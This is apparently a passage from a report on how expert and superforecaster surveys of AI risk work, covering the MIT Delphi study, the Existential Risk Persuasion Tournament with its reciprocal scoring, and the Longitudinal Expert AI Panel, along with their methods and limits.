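Suppose an expert assigns 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points to the five severity levels. The expert then puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the mean severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5.

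Each expert did this for every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The answers are forecasts conditional on each scenario. Because nobody asked the experts how likely each scenario was, their answers don't give an overall chance of catastrophe.

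### Eighteen risks above 10%

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
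| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of these five means little, since their scores are almost identical and their margins of error overlap. For weapons and cyberattacks, the margin is 15.1% to 27.5%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a convenient point of comparison and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

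With mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The drop of about ten points for dangerous capabilities roughly shows how much experts think the mitigations would help. The organisers described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a voluntary code. One panellist noticed that their own estimate had moved by about five points between the scenarios, and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

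As in ESPAI, the averages also conceal disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe.

Experts also had different events in mind. At least one added up losses over the whole five years, so $20 billion a year counted as a catastrophe, and wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed that level. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would be catastrophic on this scale even if society as a whole was flourishing. The same expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range the scale leaves out.

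Experts gave a single answer for all ten kinds of harm on the scale, including deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy, so the top result of 21.5% doesn't show how likely they thought it was that millions would die. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless presented it as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions".

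### How far the answers moved

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds and 58 (21%) dropped out. Saeri and colleagues don't report whether those who left had different views from those who stayed. If experts with minority views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would have become more alike without anyone changing their mind. The number of raters per risk ranges from 34 to 163, the same range as the number of people who claimed expertise in each area at the start, so the published averages may still include earlier answers from people who left.

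Saeri and colleagues also don't report how far the ratings moved between rounds. Other researchers could calculate this from the data they published, but the result would be hard to interpret, because the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers on the later forms to save time. If a rating stayed the same, the expert may have read the comments and kept their view, or may have skipped the question.

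The organisers did set a standard for consensus on which groups were most vulnerable to each risk and which were most responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of ratings had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a majority had to match the median exactly. (The threshold for this majority is more than 60% in the article but more than 50% in its supplement.) Experts often agreed that AI users and the wider public were highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were highly responsible. The standard measures how close the answers were but not whether the rounds brought them closer, so the experts may have agreed from the start.

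### Shared reasons or pull towards the middle

Even if a Delphi study did report its answers from every round and they moved closer together, this could be because the panelists learned something or because they were reluctant to stand apart from the others.

Take an invented panel of five experts who estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause a catastrophic power failure:

| | First answer | Second answer |
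|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4% | 12% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Expert 4 | 30% | 25% |
| Expert 5 | 60% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |

In one version of the story, the experts read each other's reasons. The two with the lowest estimates learn that grid operators have begun to let AI systems control equipment, and raise their estimates. The two with the highest learn that operators can still run the grid by hand, and lower theirs. Expert 3 already knew both facts. In another version, the experts don't read the reasons, but see that the median is 20% and move halfway towards it. Both versions produce the same estimates, and the range shrinks from 56 points to 28.

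If everyone moves only part of the way towards the median, the median can't change. So if the same people answer both times and the median shifts, something else must have influenced their answers. A steady median is much less informative, since it could occur with or without another influence. The mean can change in either case, and in this panel it drops from about 25% to 22%. The catastrophe probabilities in the MIT study are means, so movement towards the median could have changed them even if nobody had learned anything.

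When four well-informed colleagues disagree with an expert, the expert may be right to move towards the group before knowing why they disagree. But if all five do this, a reader may take the narrow range of final answers as a sign of strong evidence, believing that the experts reached similar conclusions separately when they had partly copied one another.

One way to tell whether experts now share the same reasons or only moved towards the median is to ask a conditional question, such as what each would estimate if operators could no longer run the grid by hand. Their answers should be fairly similar if they share the same reasons, but could be far apart if they only moved towards the median, because they may still have very different models.

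In the later rounds of the MIT study, experts received charts of the group's ratings, along with anonymous comments that gave reasons. Some comments suggest that reasons changed experts' minds. One expert raised their rating of education's vulnerability from minimal to high after reading other comments, and explained that schools hold sensitive records and often have weak computer support. Another revised their severity scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe harms could begin with companies cutting corners on safety.

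Other experts resisted the group. One kept their rating of governance bodies' responsibility at "minimal", arguing that holding them responsible for AI risks was like holding judges responsible for crimes. Another thought the panel's low ratings underestimated the dangers of relying too much on AI, and raised their own ratings further.

These examples show that some panellists thought for themselves, but not how many. Saeri and colleagues chose the published comments partly for being clear and concrete, and a person who quietly moves towards the majority has little reason to write a comment. Individual ratings from each round could show whether people tended to move towards the middle, but not why. Even without feedback, people who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again. To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed to randomly assign experts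 to see only the ratings, only the comments, or nothing. They showed everyone the same kind of feedback, so it is impossible to tell from the study's data whether any movement came from shared reasons or conformity.

For some purposes, the disagreements matter more than any convergence. Sarma and colleagues argue that decisionmakers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values, and the MIT comments help show this. On the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones, one expert extrapolated from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete and thought a catastrophe quite likely without new safeguards. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures, and so put less weight on the extremes. The argument about responsibility is more about values, so better data about employment would not settle it. One expert compared makers of chatbots to makers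 of solar panels, who do not have to look after coal miners who lose their jobs.

### Whether the 24 probabilities fit together

The study's 24 probabilities are compatible with anything from a 21.5% to a 100% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The same event can belong to several risks. If every catastrophe on the list also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Eighteen of the risks have at least a 10% chance each. If those 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

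The wide range also means that the numbers can add up to more than 100% without contradicting each other. It is harder to tell whether they are consistent in other ways, because the risks overlap and some cause others. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Competition between developers is dangerous mainly because it could lead to other harms on the list.

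Experts dealt with this in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe AI elsewhere, while another gave lack of transparency only a small chance of harm because its consequences were already counted under other risks. The ranking could look quite different if the whole panel had followed either approach.

Another problem is that different people rated different risks. Suppose event X can happen only if event Y happens, so X can't be more likely than Y. One expert gives X 20% and Y 25%, and another gives X 2% and Y 10%. Both are consistent. But if the first rates only X and the second only Y, the published figures will be 20% for X and 10% for Y, which wrongly makes X more likely than Y. Researchers could use the MIT data to check whether people who rated several related risks were consistent, but even if they were, the averages might not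 be.

The claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations has no clear meaning for one of them, harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covers this risk, and experts interpreted the question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues left their answers about it out of the main charts.

### Live discussion in the OECD project

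The computer scientists in the OECD's project on AI and skills discussed their ratings in a meeting instead of exchanging anonymous comments. A meeting works better when only one or two people know about a relevant system, because they can describe it and the others can ask whether it does what the question requires. In a plain survey, their ratings would have little effect on the median. A Delphi panellist can put the same information in a comment, but the others may not read it, and nobody can ask a follow-up question until the next round.

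The OECD's experts could see who was speaking, however, so speakers' reputations and confidence may have influenced them more than in an anonymous study. Each new Delphi round also lets experts record changes of mind, which the OECD's experts often voiced only in the meeting.

The OECD's ratings are also easier to check than the MIT panel's estimates. The OECD asked whether AI could answer particular test questions, so researchers can give at least some of those questions to an AI system, which could reveal that the group had agreed on a wrong answer. The MIT panel's estimates concern harms up to 2030, most of them under scenarios that may never come about exactly as described.

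### Language models as moderators and panellists

A three-round Delphi study can take months, and experts' time is the main resource it uses. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving part of the work to language models. A model could moderate the study by summarising the comments between rounds. It could also serve as a panellist, often in the role of a particular kind of expert, giving estimates and reasons and then revising them after seeing the other answers.

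The MIT study used language models to help summarise experts' comments. In an example from the third round, a summary labelled as AI-generated appears above the comments on AI that pursues its own goals. The summary is short and covers several points of view, but it also shows how a moderator can influence a panel. One expert had written that AI systems might carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that mitigations could possibly prevent a catastrophe. The summary quotes the warning but omits the more hopeful point about mitigations, and it describes the comments on mitigations as mostly sceptical. That may well be fair to the comments as a whole, but people who read only the summary would have got a more pessimistic impression of this expert's reasoning.

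Panellists clearly read the summaries. One quoted a sentence from this summary, about whether AI can have goals at all, and argued against it at length. Saeri and colleagues also let experts open the full comments, and say they checked all AI-assisted content. But they did not compare panels that saw AI summaries with panels that saw human-written ones, so it is unknown how the AI summaries affected the ratings.

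Using models as panellists raises more serious doubts. Ten copies of one model in ten different roles have learned from the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different training and experience. One of the main reasons to ask experts is to learn what they have noticed at work and never written down. A model in the role of a power-grid engineer can draw on what engineers have published, but not on this unwritten knowledge.

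Comparing a panel of models with a panel of experts would answer only part of this objection. If their estimates matched closely, the models might have learned to reason as the experts do, or their training data might have included the experts' published estimates. A match also would not show whether either panel was right. A fairer test would ask both panels new questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and score them once the answers are known.

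## Forecasters and specialists debating in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists spent four months predicting threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. FRI offered them prizes for good forecasts and good arguments. ESPAI and the MIT Delphi study recorded the views of people who work on AI or its risks, while the XPT also compared specialists' views with those of people chosen for accurate forecasting.

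### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps these numbers, but her tables list 88 superforecasters.) FRI chose the specialists from hundreds of applicants, based on their publications and work history. Thirty-two worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate change, and 15 on long-run risks to humanity. The tournament had dozens of questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 and 2100.

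The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and discussed their forecasts.
3. FRI combined the teams, so that superforecasters and specialists worked together.
4. The mixed teams saw other teams' work and could respond to it.

Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October. Each team wrote a rationale that summarised its members' main arguments, including arguments for forecasts that most of the team rejected.

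FRI could reward accuracy on near-term questions once the outcomes were known. For years after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. It also gave prizes for rationales. According to its post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, FRI was exploring bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts well, with the aim of rewarding arguments that made other people more accurate. On questions about 2100, nobody can yet tell whether a persuasive argument made people's forecasts more or less accurate.

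### How reciprocal scoring works

A prize for accuracy is no use on a question about human extinction by 2100. If humans go extinct, nobody will be alive to collect it, and if they don't, most of the forecasters will be dead before the question resolves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such questions poorly, partly because feedback comes so slowly.

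In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed getting round this by rewarding people for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. In their version, the organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster submits one number, and the closer it is to the other team's median, the larger the prize.

Suppose a forecaster named Dana thinks there is a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Her prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her answer and the other team's median. If she answers 12% and the median is 10%, the gap is two points and she wins $96.

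Dana doesn't know the median when she answers. If she thinks the other team is as skilled as she is and has the same evidence, she will expect its median to be close to her own estimate, say 10% or 14% with equal probability. But she may instead think that the other team doesn't take AI seriously, and expect a median of 2% or 6%. Her average prize would be:

| What Dana expects of the other team | If she answers 12% | If she answers 4% |
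|---|---|---|
| A median of 10% or 14% | $96 | $32 |
| A median of 2% or 6% | $32 | $96 |

In both cases she believes the true chance is 12%. She earns most by reporting 12% if she trusts the other team, but if she thinks that team is biased, she earns three times as much by reporting the bias as by reporting 12%.

Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards honesty only if a forecaster's best guess of the group's answer is also her own best estimate of the truth. Otherwise, the results can look better than they are. If everyone on both teams privately believed 12% but expected everyone else to say 4%, they would all answer 4% and win the full prize, and the organisers would see two independent teams in perfect agreement.

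Karger, Monrad and colleagues also describe the choice with a formula. They assume that a forecaster cares about being right as well as about the prize. If *a* is the weight she gives to being right and *p* the weight she gives to the prize, her best answer is

(*a* × her own estimate + *p* × the answer she expects from the group) ÷ (*a* + *p*).

If Dana expects the group to say 4% and gives the two equal weight, she answers 8%. If the prize matters three times as much to her, she answers 6%. A larger prize may make her work harder, but it also moves her answer closer to the group's. If she expects the group to agree with her, the weights don't change her answer.

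The paper's main solution to this problem is to recruit people with good forecasting records. Forecasters have less reason to expect bias from people they know have been well calibrated in the past. This solution is weaker for AI, because a specialist could accept that superforecasters are excellent at predicting elections and still expect them to be wrong about AI in 2100.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article that nobody else has will earn more by ignoring it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the team's median will move only if the person who finds the article convinces many of the others. Convincing them may be easy when the evidence is a newly published death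 rate, but very hard when it is an intuition from ten years of training neural networks.

Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing any research. Asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero and collect their prizes. The paper's solution relies on everyone knowing that at least one person will do the research regardless of what the others do. If the others must match that person to win the prize, they have to do the research too.

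### Testing the method and its assumption

To find out whether reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tried it on questions that resolved within a month. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to predict things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. They randomly split people into three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, people who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

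This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort. But few participants would have had reason to think that superforecasters were biased about the weather, so the experiment mostly tested the first row of Dana's table.

A second study used the method in the summer of 2020, when two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of several COVID-19 policies, such as a mask mandate, would save. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83) without communicating, but they were too optimistic about the death toll. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they described the difference as small, about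 15% on average.

A survey on a different subject tests the assumption more directly. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. The experts then guessed the median answer of their own expert group, and part of their pay depended on the accuracy of this guess.

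| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30% | 15% |

If people's best guess of their group's answer matched their own estimate, the last two columns would be about equal. They are about equal for the philosophers and other academics, but the AI researchers and policy experts guessed 18 points too low. If they had been allowed only one number, with a prize for matching their colleagues, they might have reported about 32% when the typical member believed 50%. The professional forecasters guessed twice the actual figure, though there were only seven of them.

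Caviola and Saad suggest several reasons for the low guesses. The AI experts may have thought they had insights their colleagues lacked, or that their colleagues were too cautious. People may also avoid saying in public that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make this view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expected digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this. The groups were small, and reciprocal scoring requires people chosen for their forecasting records, which Caviola and Saad's participants were not. Still, the result shows that experts can be badly wrong about what their colleagues believe, even when paid to get it right.

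FRI avoided part of this problem in the XPT by asking participants for their own forecast and then, separately, for their predictions of what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. Dana could answer 12% for herself and 4% for the others, so she would have no reason to hide her belief. But the reciprocal score depends only on her predictions of other people. It may help identify who is skilled, but it doesn't directly reward her for the accuracy of her own forecast.

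### What the two groups predicted

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause each were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
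| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists thus gave extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030 the ratio was 200, though both groups thought it very unlikely. The MIT panel's much higher figures for 2030 aren't comparable, because its definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion.

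The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one from AI. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was receiving too little attention at the time. When FRI asked the superforecasters after the tournament to divide $50 billion from scratch, they gave the most to nuclear risk.

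People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the fifth of AI specialists with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI specialists. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%. If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting events, this supports the lower numbers. But the top fifth of AI specialists was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than specialists because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, but they were no better at predicting specialists' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

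### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that forecasters and specialists did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, since people who do that should usually move closer together as they learn what the others know.

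Part of the gap probably existed before anyone made a forecast, because worried people were more likely to sign up as specialists, much as with the Summit on Existential Security. FRI advertised for participants on the effective altruism movement's forum, where concern about AI is common. The call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

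Self-selection can explain why the specialists started out worried, but not why they stayed worried. It also doesn't show that they were wrong, since some may have entered the field because they found the arguments convincing. Nor is the worry confined to people who volunteer for such tournaments. The median answer in the 2023 ESPAI was 5%, though its question was broader.

Another possibility is that the two groups never really debated each other. By the time specialists and superforecasters met in the same teams, they had already been working for months. Some participants said that they had lost motivation by then, that nothing required them to keep commenting, and that written threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The money may not have helped much either. In *The Extinction Tournament*,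 the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that anyone would carefully optimise such low probabilities for a tiny reward. Even under an ordinary Brier score, if extinction doesn't happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38% scores about 0.00001. The lower forecast improves the score by less than a thousandth of a point.

Weak engagement is a plausible reason why people didn't move further, but it doesn't explain what they disagreed about. In the team rationales, some of the arguments for low numbers used base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Humanity has never died out, and bold predictions about AI have often failed. The definition of extinction was also very hard to meet. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in isolated tribes that don't depend on the outside world. An AI system would have to find and kill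 nearly all of them, even though they posed no threat to it, while governments with large armies tried to stop it. A forecaster who multiplies the chances of all these steps will get a small number, and may reasonably think that a clever scenario involving nanobots is not enough to raise it much.

The opposing argument is that base rates are least useful for things that have never happened, and there is no record of how often a species survives after building machines more capable than itself. Forecasters who argued for higher numbers thought such machines could improve themselves, invent weapons nobody has yet imagined, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other goal, which would kill even remote tribes without any need to find them. They also pointed out that AI had recently advanced faster than many experts had predicted. If they are right, multiplying a human attacker's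 chances of success at each step gives a number that is far too low.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where they could not be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. However, someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only after it becomes far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence of bias. Superforecasters will not get feedback on their 2100 forecasts either, so they face the same temptation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run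 accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the questions that have since resolved do not favour either side.

The clearest evidence that the groups had different implicit models comes from conditional questions that FRI asked after the tournament. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. It also asked about a purely economic milestone, a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. The medians of those who answered were:

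| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if the economic milestone is reached by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if the economic milestone is reached by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raises both groups' estimates, but the specialists' is still six times as high, so the groups also disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. We can roughly compare the effects of the two disagreements by assuming that AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' answers then imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 (0.225 ÷ 1), and the specialists' imply 33% (2 ÷ 6). Adopting the specialists' view of when AGI will arrive would raise the superforecasters'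 estimate of extinction from 0.225% to 0.33%, while adopting their view of what happens afterwards would raise it to 1.35%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, and the questions asked after the tournament covered extinction from any cause.

The specialists' estimate for 2100 is half as high with the economic milestone as with AGI, while the superforecasters' estimate is the same for both. The specialists may have pictured AGI as something more powerful than a machine that makes the economy grow very fast. If so, the two groups may have been thinking of different things when they answered the same question about AGI.

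The two groups may also disagree about how quickly AI could destroy humanity. Given AGI by 2070, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate of the risk but raises the specialists' by only a sixth. Some superforecasters apparently think AI could destroy humanity, but more slowly than the specialists expect. This fits a later FRI study of why people disagree about AI risk, in which even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, a finding that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights.

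## Repeated, checkable questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that FRI has sent to the same people about once a month since June 2025. Four months of debate in the XPT had not brought its two sides together, and FRI designed LEAP without teams or debates. Panellists answer alone, mostly about things that can later be measured, such as the share of American electricity that AI uses. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create LEAP, and FRI plans to continue it for at least three.

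"Longitudinal" means that the researchers follow the same people over time, whereas ESPAI invites a new sample in each round.

### Who joined

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the recruitment and the first three waves. FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and drew up lists for four groups:

| Group | Main sources | On the list | Took part |
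|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited AI authors, top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8%) |
| Economics | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, conferences on AI | 773 | 66 (9%) |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3%) |
| Policy | Research staff at think tanks | 881 | 96 (11%) |

About 7% of the people on these lists took part. That is lower than the response rate in any ESPAI round, though ESPAI asked people to complete one survey and FRI asked them to complete surveys for years. FRI also let invitees recommend others, and asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. At least one of the first three waves was completed by 339 experts. They included 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists, grouped by current employer.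 Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

Some kinds of expert were much more willing to join than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, which did not change the typical forecast. But weighting can't correct the bias if the few company researchers who joined think differently from their colleagues who didn't. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so FRI misses answers from the people who probably know the most.

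Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. FRI adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts.

### Asking for a range and scoring it

Each survey has five or six questions. When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give three quantiles, the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The experts' median answers for the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%.

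FRI scores the three values separately. For the 25% value, the penalty for an answer that is too high is three times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount. Someone who answers 9% gets a penalty of 3 if the true share turns out to be 5%, and a penalty of 1 if it turns out to be 13%, although both are four points away. A panellist therefore does best by choosing a number that the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below, which is what a 25% value means. For the 75% value FRI reverses the penalties, and for the median it makes them equal.

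Before they answer each question, panellists see past data and a written rule for how it will be resolved. Even so, Murphy and colleagues discarded one of the first 18 questions, on how many school hours pupils would spend with AI tutors, because people had understood it in opposite ways. If no suitable data exist on the resolution date, FRI plans to ask the panellists for their best estimates of the true value and judge the forecasts against those.

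### From free text to forecasting questions

For some questions, FRI let the panellists supply the list of items to ask about, whereas survey organisers usually choose the causes in advance, as Müller and Bostrom did when they gave respondents a list of research approaches to tick. In Wave 1, the panellists described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025 and those they thought experts would name in 2030. FRI condensed the answers into seven limitations, including made-up facts, shallow reasoning, a lack of long-term memory, and limited self-monitoring and continual learning. In Wave 2, FRI asked what percentage of the expert panellists would agree at the end of 2030 that each was a serious limitation.

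FRI did the same with barriers to AI use. Panellists described them in their own words in Wave 2, then made forecasts about eight of them in Wave 3, including unreliability, regulation and cost.

These questions elicit a part of experts' implicit models that a date for AGI doesn't show. Answers to the Wave 2 question would probably have shown that the invented expert B expected AI systems to keep learning after training and that A did not. FRI did not ask how likely AGI would be if systems could do this, so the answers would not have shown how many other obstacles each expert saw.

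### Comparing the reasons for high and low forecasts

Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words. Experts wrote about 460,000 of these, and the public wrote well over half. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words.

Murphy and colleagues analyse these reasons one question at a time, comparing those of people who gave high forecasts with those of people who gave low ones. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, six of which were still unsolved in July 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of experts put the 2040 chance at about 30% or lower, and another quarter put it at 81% or higher.

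Part of the disagreement was about AI. Experts with high forecasts often mentioned that AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. Experts with low forecasts tended to distrust company announcements and thought language models could apply known techniques but not invent the new ideas that these problems require.

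Another part of the disagreement was about the question itself. Many experts with low forecasts pointed out that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award of the prize, so they thought the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do. Experts also disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Those with high forecasts tended to count any real acceleration of the work, while those with low forecasts wanted a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. Someone could therefore give a low number for 2027 and still be very optimistic about AI's mathematical ability.

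Murphy and colleagues mostly call a reason common or frequent without counting it, so it is hard to tell whether ten people gave it or a hundred. Comparing high forecasts with low ones also leaves out people who made the same forecast for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) noticed such cases in Wave 4, at the end of 2025. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panellists explained high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. A panellist from each group could give the same forecast, but a crash in AI shares would confirm the first one's model and contradict the second's.

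These disagreements don't seem to depend on profession. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast that clearly concerned AI progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. So they found little support for the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company researchers optimistic. With only 68 to 119 people per group, though, they could have missed modest differences. Superforecasters also gave answers similar to the experts' on most questions, whereas in the XPT the two groups' forecasts of extinction had differed widely.

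### A share of panellists reported as a probability

In Wave 1, FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, and does years of research in days or weeks. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario.

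A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panellist gives the rapid world a 25% chance. If it comes about, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 5%. Her mean forecast of the share is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 5% = 26%.

Her median forecast is 5%, because she thinks there is a 75% chance that the share will be 5%. FRI scores this kind of question by squared error, so her mean forecast, 26%, is the better answer to report. If FRI scored by the plain distance between forecast and result, 5% would be better.

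In her case, the mean happens to be close to the 25% she started with. Other people could give the same answer with very different beliefs:

| Chance of the rapid world | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if not | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 5% | 26% |
| 2% | 60% | 25% | 26% |
| 40% | 60% | 3% | 26% |

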